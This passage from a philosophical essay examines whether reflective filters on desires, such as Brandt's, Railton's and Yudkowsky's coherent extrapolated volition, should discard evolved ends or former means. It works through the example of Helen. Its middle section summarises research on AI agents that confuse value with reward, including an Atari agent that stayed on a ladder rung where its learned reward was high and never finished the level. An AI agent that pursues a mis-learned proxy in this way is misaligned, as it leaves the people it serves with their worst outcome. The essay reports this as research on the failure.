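3. She brings these facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, such as when she is about to move money into savings.
4. Nobody influences her with prestige, value-laden language, rewards or punishments, and she does not use artificial relaxation.
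5. If the desire disappears, it was irrational. If it survives, it is rational.

The repetition matters because Brandt based the procedure on a theory of learning. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper explains that the procedure targets childhood associations. A child associates two things because they occur together, then extends the association to anything similar. For example, a child bitten by one dog may come to fear all dogs. Correcting this requires learning to notice the differences between cases, which takes practice.

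The learning equation for the dumplings gives a rough idea of how much practice is needed. Suppose the saver's liking for money starts at 1, each vivid session counts as an experience without a reward, and each such experience removes a fifth of her remaining liking. Her liking falls to 0.8 after one session and to about 0.11 after ten. Knowing the facts would not be enough. Piper gives the example of a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. Cognitive psychotherapy is supposed to make such a fact affect what she wants now.

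Brandt also lists four kinds of mistaken desire, each of which has a faulty origin:

- Some depend on false beliefs. A man may want to be a doctor because he once thought, wrongly, that any other career would break his parents' hearts.
- Some come from other people's attitudes rather than from experience. Someone brought up to look down on manual work might have liked it if they had tried it.
- Some generalise from an untypical example, as when one bite leads to a fear of all dogs.
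- Some are exaggerated because of early deprivation. A child who never had enough money may grow up to want far more of it than they can enjoy.

For Brandt, a desire is irrational if it would not survive knowledge of the facts, whatever its origin. This list looks like an origin test, and its last item might well describe a miser, but Brandt treats a faulty origin only as a sign that a desire would not survive. He accepts the awkward consequence that some desires count as rational because they were learned so firmly in childhood that nothing would extinguish them.

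### Do vivid facts improve desires?

Sennett thinks Brandt should not have accepted this consequence. A man may drink until he has lost his family, his job and his friends, and still want to drink after thinking vividly about all of it. Brandt's definition makes this desire rational. The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested using more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. But if we can already tell which desires are clearly mistaken, we must be judging them by something other than whether they survive reflection.

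Sennett also reasonably asks why it matters so much that facts can change a desire, since drugs and conditioning can too. Piper similarly objects that Brandt has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. A love of money that grew by association may well fade when the association weakens, but so might a love of music that grew the same way. This would show how the two desires work, but not whether either is a mistake.

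Velleman objects that we can vividly represent the same fact in different words or pictures, and these may affect our desires differently, so the facts alone do not determine what a person would want after the procedure. The saver could look at a graph of her savings, imagine herself at eighty in a warm room, or picture, just as accurately, a neighbour who lost his pension. Her love of money might fade after the first two and grow stronger after the third. *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* argues that no single notion of vividness explains both what we can learn from imagination and why it sometimes moves us.

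A defender of Brandt could require a desire to survive every accurate representation of the facts, but very few desires would meet that standard. Requiring a desire to survive only one such representation would rule out almost no desires.

Allan Gibbard argues in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vividly imagining facts can also make our desires worse. Someone who dwelt on what happens inside people's digestive systems might no longer want to eat with friends. An honest official who vividly imagined everything a bribe could buy might start to want one. Neither seems more rational as a result. Neil Sinhababu's theory of desire suggests why. As Miyazono explains it, vividly representing things we associate with the object of a desire increases the desire's effects. So a vivid image may strengthen a temptation even if it has no bearing on whether we should give in.

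One reply is to ask the informed person for advice instead of copying her desires. The philosopher Peter Railton, quoted in Loeb (1995), holds that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed. An informed diner may feel too sick to eat and still want her ordinary self to go on enjoying dinner with friends. Rosati (1995) calls such accounts "Ideal Advisor" views. The reply works well for the diner but less well for the official, because once the bribe has tempted him, he might want his ordinary self to take it.

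Railton's question is better than Brandt's for desires that began as means. Brandt asks whether Carla would still love swimming after thinking hard about the facts. Railton asks whether an informed Carla would want to go on loving it, which is closer to what we want a reflection filter to test.

### A friend, a craftsman and a miser

Nadia joins a firm and makes friends with Tom because he knows how people get promoted. She has lunch with him every week and laughs at his jokes. Twenty years later they have both retired, Tom can do nothing for her career, and she drives two hours to sit with him in hospital.

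Aristotle observed that friendships based on advantage end when the advantage does. This is true of friends who are still only means to each other, but Nadia has known for years that Tom has no influence. Thinking about it more vividly is unlikely to end their friendship, and she would hardly want it to.

Tom might be hurt if he learned how their friendship began. He could reasonably resent the flattery and wonder whether she is still after something. She may owe him an apology for how she treated him at first, but offering to end the friendship would be a strange way to apologize.

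The joiner is in a similar position. At seventy he has a pension and makes chairs for his neighbours for free. He learned the craft only for wages that he no longer needs, and this gives him no reason to stop. At forty, with three children, he may have spent so long on each chair that he couldn't pay the rent. He had a reason to work faster then, but only because he needed the money. He would have had the same reason if he had taken up joinery as a hobby and started selling chairs later.

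The saver seems different. Suppose she sits in a cold flat and has not seen her sister for nine years, although she would like to be warm and misses her sister. She has good reason to want her love of money to weaken. We can check whether the origin of that love is part of the reason by comparing her with two other people.

One is a man who has loved handling coins since before he knew they could buy anything. He too sits in a cold flat and misses his sister. He never loved money as a means, so a norm against former means would not apply to him, but he has just as much reason as our saver to turn on the heating. The other is a woman who began saving after losing her job, as our saver did. She also loves to watch her balance grow, but she keeps her flat warm and sees her sister every summer, so there is little reason to take this pleasure away from her.

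The objection to the saver's love of money is that it harms other things she wants. Stanovich looks for this kind of conflict among inherited desires. Some people would add that friends and well-made chairs are worth caring about for their own sake and that a bank balance is not. They may be right, but that objection would apply equally to the man who never wanted money as a means.

Her original reason for saving can still help her understand the desire. She began to save because she was frightened, so she might ask whether she still is. If her wish to save weakens after a few weeks of looking at her pension statements, part of it was still a means to security. If it doesn't weaken, she has to decide what to do about it based on her life now.

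A former purpose can also matter because other people still hold it. Suppose a treasurer collects money to repair the roof of a village hall, but comes to love seeing the fund grow and keeps putting off the repairs. He ought to spend the money on the roof, because the villagers gave it for that purpose and still want the repairs done. That would be true even if he had always loved large balances.

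### Mistaking a means for an end

The opposite mistake is to treat something as an end when the person still wants it only as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show how much damage this can do when an AI system learns what people want by watching their choices. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she would rather have that.

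Their mathematical example has three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. We can think of these as looking for work, working and payday. The person's true reward is 0 for each step spent looking for work, −1 for each step at work and a large number *M* for payday. An agent looking for work has a small chance ε of finding it at each step. Once at work, it can stay there or move on to payday, and after payday it has to look for work again.

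Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15. Finding work then takes 15 steps on average, so a full round takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. This is the best the agent can do for the person. The worst is to stay at work forever without reaching payday, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the agent has wrongly learned that the reward for working is 2 instead of −1. By its own estimate, staying at work earns 2 per step, while a full round earns (20 + 2) ÷ 17, or about 1.29 per step. So it stays at work forever, and the person gets the worst possible result. The longer it takes to find work, the smaller the error that is enough to cause this. If finding work takes 20 steps on average, a mistaken reward of 1, a twentieth of *M*, is enough.

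The general result concerns agents that confuse reward with value. The reward *r* of a state is how much the person wants it for its own sake, and its value *V* is how good the person's prospects are from there. Working has a low reward but a high value, because payday comes next. Apart from differences of scale, the agent's mistaken reward function is a mixture of the two:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × *r* + β × *V*

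Here β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the agent will stay at work forever if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, this happens for any β above about 0.13.

They also show how an agent could come to make this mistake. A common method for learning rewards assumes that people choose between short stretches of experience by comparing only the reward within each. If people also consider where each stretch leaves them, the method can learn value instead of reward. Something like this seems to have happened in an earlier study of Atari games, where an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent stayed on the top rung, where its learned reward was high, and never finished the level.

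The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar problems when the end is hard to reach often but an unrewarding means is easy to repeat.

None of this counts against a means that has become an end, because *r* already includes everything the person wants for its own sake. Suppose work is worth −1 per step to an apprentice, but 2 to the old joiner, who has come to love it. If the agent keeps the apprentice at work forever, he gets the worst possible result. If it keeps the joiner at work forever, he gets 2 per step, more than the 1.29 he would get from going round for his wages. If the agent reset the joiner's reward for work to −1 because he first worked for the money, it would send him round for his wages, and he would lose about 0.7 per step.

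The agent cannot easily tell the two men apart while both are paid, because both come to the workshop each morning. It would learn more by seeing which of them still came after the wages stopped.

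## Should reflection ignore both kinds of origin?

Once we know that the old joiner would come to the workshop without pay, it no longer matters that he first came for the wages. His history helped us find out what he wanted, and perhaps a desire's history has no other use. If so, a reflection filter doesn't need an origin test. It should start with a person's desires as they are, correct her beliefs, give her time to think, and keep whatever she still wants.

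We can try this out on one person. Helen is 58 and has six values:

- She loves her son.
- She loves sweet food, although her blood sugar is rising.
- She likes saving money. She started at 24, after bailiffs took her father's furniture, and now enjoys watching the balance grow.
- She binds books. She learned the trade for the wages, and since retiring she has done it for friends, unpaid.
- Every New Year's Eve she eats soup in the garden with her family, whatever the weather. Her family believes that her great-grandfather began the custom.
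- She wants to leave her brother out of her will, because she believes he sold their mother's ring. In fact, their mother gave it to a nurse.

The first two are evolved ends, and the next two are former means. The soup is neither, and the wish about the will is based on an error.

### What "screening off" means

In the argument over rude managers, one commenter wrote that it doesn't intrinsically matter whether evolution or a person's own reasoning produced a behaviour, and that its origin is "screened off by what you are in this moment". In probability theory, one fact screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't improve our prediction.

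Suppose a surgeon wants to know whether a patient can safely receive type A blood. If one parent is type AB and the other is type O, the patient has an even chance of being type A or type B, so it helps to know the parents' types. But once the laboratory finds that the patient is type A, the parents' types add nothing:

P(safe | patient's type, parents' types) = P(safe | patient's type)

In the same way, the bailiffs can affect what Helen would want after reflection only through their lasting effects on her, such as her memories, habits and fears. Someone who knew everything about her present state of mind could not predict her choices any better by learning about the bailiffs.

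Only Helen's whole state of mind screens off her history, though. Another woman might like saving just as much without sharing Helen's fears, and new information might then affect the two differently. In practice, nobody knows Helen's whole mind, so her history is still useful evidence, just as information about a patient's parents is still useful to a surgeon whose laboratory is unreliable.

Screening off also concerns prediction, whereas a filter is for deciding what to keep. A stolen bicycle may ride exactly like one from a shop, but it still has to go back to its owner. The conclusion that origins don't matter needs a further premise, that a filter should treat two people alike if they are alike now in every respect. The case of Ruth and Sam, whose love of music differs only in its evolutionary history, makes this premise plausible. Nobody has a claim on Ruth's love of music as the owner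 has on a stolen bicycle.

The commenter did not mean that people should accept whatever they find in themselves. People may want to disown some of it, and we should repair evolution's mistakes even though nobody is to blame for them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a filter that starts from people's present selves. Yudkowsky wanted to specify what a very powerful AI should do on behalf of humanity, but he explains the idea with a single person, Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. More generally, he is interested in what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

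None of these conditions refers to where a desire came from. Helen's wish about her will resembles Fred's request for box A, so she would probably lose that wish if she knew more. If she would rather not have a final desire, such as her craving for sweet food, being more the person she wished she were could change it too.

History does matter in one of Yudkowsky's examples. Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The history of Fred's mind shows that he actually hates Steve and invented this reason as an excuse. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The history shows which motive Fred is acting on, but it is Fred's own opinion of hatred that counts against that motive.

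Yudkowsky adds that the procedure should include only the desires Fred would want it to include, so a person's own preferences about the origins of their desires can count. If Helen could not bear to have any pleasure because of the bailiffs, that would be a reason to remove her love of saving. Someone convinced after reflection that evolved desires are tainted could exclude their own.

But a designer should not impose that conviction on everyone else. Yudkowsky discusses a similar suggestion, that the procedure should extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He replies that preferring compassion is itself a human judgement, and that he would rather extrapolate people's ability to make such judgements than have the designers guess the results. The same reply works against a designer who distrusts evolved ends or former means.

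*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* does not distinguish between those two kinds of desire. The closest it comes is a remark that anything a person says we should care about has a physical explanation, and that this does not make the thing less valuable. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a value is worthless merely because something caused it, but it doesn't show that all causes are equally acceptable, since a value implanted by hypnosis also has a physical explanation.

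### Causal validity

Yudkowsky had paid much more attention to causes three years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He wanted an AI to be able to examine how it came to have its goals, and called this "causal validity". His institute's guidelines, quoted in *SIAI critique*, required an AI to model the causal process that led to its creation.

Suppose an AI is typing the word "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the first two letters. Unless the AI has a specific reason to think the "q" is an improvement, it should delete the letter. Yudkowsky calls whatever produced the "q" an "extraneous cause". A programmer's typing error or radiation that flips a bit in memory can affect an AI's goals in a similar way, and the AI should correct these effects too.

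Yudkowsky thinks people's ideas about validity depend on a rule: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Someone applying this rule to Helen might say that her love for her son has no validity because natural selection, which produced it, has none. Yudkowsky considers the rule very useful for finding errors but fundamentally flawed, because it has no stopping point. There were no valid causes on Earth before life began, so if anything is valid now, something without validity must have produced something valid. The rule would also remove any reason for using it, just as a test for evolved ends would.

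Yudkowsky's alternative is "renormalization", in which the whole system judges its parts and its own causal history. An AI could then reject a goal because of how it arose, but it would be using its current standards to do so.

We should be careful about applying even this version to people. The stray "q" is a mistake because the AI meant to type a particular word, and a corrupted goal is a mistake because the programmers meant the AI to have a different one. But nobody planned which desires Helen would have. Even if her parents had, their plans would no more bind her than the farmers' plans bound the daughter they had so that she could milk the cows.

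Some of the details carry over better. Yudkowsky treats false beliefs and rationalisations as especially suspect causes of a value, which seems right for people too. He also discusses cases in which someone is sure something is wrong but can't fully explain why. If their stated reason turns out to be mistaken, he wants the AI to look for a better one before dropping the objection.

This is good advice about Helen's brother. If she learns the truth about the ring and still wants to leave him out, the ring may not have been her only reason. Perhaps he never visited their mother in hospital. A friend could ask whether she has another reason, but should accept her answer. Yudkowsky himself warns that people should not override a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees.

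### Six values and four filters

We can apply four filters to Helen's values. The first removes evolved ends, and the second removes former means. Under the third, she learns the facts relevant to the beliefs she can state and thinks them over. Under the fourth, she also looks into how each desire arose, to find beliefs and conflicts she may have missed.

| Value | Remove evolved ends | Remove former means | Add facts only | Add facts and use origin as evidence |
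|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of her son | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Sweet food | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept, but she tries to weaken it |
| Saving money | Kept | Removed | Kept | Kept, but weaker |
| Bookbinding | Kept | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Soup in the garden | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Leaving out her brother | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |

Helen's wish about the will, in the bottom row, gives the oddest result. It is the one wish she would clearly be better off without, yet both origin tests keep it because it is neither an evolved end nor a former means. It is also hard to accept that she should stop loving her son or give up bookbinding.

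Removing her taste for sweet food or her love of saving seems more reasonable, but only because both can cause trouble. The second filter treats her love of saving and her love of bookbinding alike, although only her love of saving shows any sign of resting on a mistake.

The fourth filter uncovers that mistake. At 24, Helen guaranteed a loan for her father. He paid it off years ago but never told her, and she has half assumed since then that the lender might come after her flat. She would not have mentioned the loan if someone had asked why she saves, because she thinks of saving as something she enjoys. It comes up when someone asks how she began saving. Once she knows that the loan is settled, she saves less, though she still likes to see the balance grow.

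Under a perfect version of the third filter, Helen would have learned about the loan anyway, along with every other relevant fact. The last two columns would then be the same, as the screening-off argument implies. But nobody can go through every fact with her, so it helps to know where to look.

Her craving for sweet food never depended on a belief. Once she knows this, she can stop waiting for the facts about her blood sugar to weaken the craving and try to reduce it some other way.

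The story Helen believed about her great-grandfather and the soup is also wrong, since an aunt copied the custom from a magazine in 1974. Helen laughs when she finds out and goes on eating soup in the garden, because her love of the custom did not depend on the story.

How long we should go on worrying about a desire's origin depends on how reliable our checks are. Suppose that 60% of desires that began in fear rest on a hidden false belief, compared with 10% of other desires. Suppose also that correcting the belief gets rid of nine in ten of the desires that rest on it, and doesn't affect the others. If a desire that began in fear survives the check, the chance that it still rests on a false belief is

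(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.13

For a desire that didn't begin in fear, the chance is only about 0.01. So it would be worth asking Helen again about her saving, but probably not about her bookbinding. If her saving survived a second, independent check, the chance would fall to about 0.015, and its origin in fear would hardly matter.

### Desires that someone else planted

None of Helen's six values was instilled by someone who wanted to use her. Critics of the screening-off view can object that a filter without an origin test would protect values produced by manipulation, addiction or deprivation, as long as they were firmly enough established.

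In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works at philosophy for twelve hours a day because she has come to value it above almost everything else. Beth has wider interests until their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values. The two women now care about philosophy in the same way, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous in this respect. If he is right, how a person acquired her values can matter even when we know everything about her present make-up.

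This is a problem for Yudkowsky because he says extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self". If the brainwashers have changed Beth's current self, extrapolation may lead her to different values than it otherwise would have.

A defender of the screening-off view can reply that manipulation usually leaves problems that a filter can detect. Suppose the leader of a sect had befriended Helen after her divorce and taught her to live for his approval. She might believe that he can cure illnesses, and she might miss the friends he told her to avoid. Learning how he recruited her would give us a reason to look for such problems, but the reasons for removing her devotion would be the lie about his cures and the conflict between her devotion and her friendships.

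Much the same is true of addiction. Most addicts also want things they are losing to the drug, and a filter that requires clear thinking can be applied only after they sober up. But someone who has sobered up, knows what they are losing and has no regrets might still want the drug, as Brandt's critics pointed out about drinkers.

With deprivation, the problem is often a missing desire. A girl from a village where girls never go to school may be content to keep house. An origin test could remove her contentment but couldn't give her a wish to read, though spending time at a school might. Yudkowsky considers the more extreme case of infants, who have no wish to become adults. If we extrapolated only what is already in an infant's mind, the result might be nothing like an adult human. He suspects that other people's wishes may have to count in this case. The present self seems a poor starting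 point for someone who has had little chance to develop.

The hardest case is a planted desire that survives full reflection. Suppose Beth finds out exactly what the dean did. She reads her old diaries, spends a month with the friends she used to see, and is still glad that she now lives for philosophy. She has no false beliefs, and nothing she wants conflicts with her new devotion. If we treat the devotion's origin only as evidence of such problems, it gives us no reason to remove the devotion, even though the brainwashing may also be why she is glad to have it.

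Twenty years after the brainwashing, it would probably be wrong to change Beth back. She would have students and friends she had met through philosophy, and we would be interfering with her mind a second time against her will. On the morning after the brainwashing, however, most people would want to restore her old values if they could, because she had plans of her own the day before and had not agreed to the change.

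We could apply the filter twice, once to Beth as she is and once to Beth as she was before the brainwashing. If she would have come to love philosophy anyway, the dean made no difference to the outcome. If the results differ, the present Beth's approval cannot settle which result to follow. The wrong done to the earlier Beth is then a reason to give her wishes some weight, especially soon after the brainwashing.

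Another reason not to ignore manipulation is that doing so could encourage it. Suppose a filter's results will decide who inherits Helen's money, and a nephew has a drug that would make her adore him. If the filter kept any desire that was firm enough, he would have a good reason to use it. Yudkowsky wanted to rule out something similar when he wrote that manipulating a programmer's brain doesn't change morality. A filter could likewise disregard any desire that someone planted to influence its results.

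That would be an origin test, and it seems reasonable. It would be hard to say exactly where manipulation begins, because parents and advertisers also shape people's desires without asking. If the test covered every influence a person had not chosen, it would remove almost everything she learned as a child. But a test for manipulation gives no reason to remove evolved ends or former means as such. Natural selection was not trying to influence anyone, and Helen took up saving and bookbinding for her own purposes.
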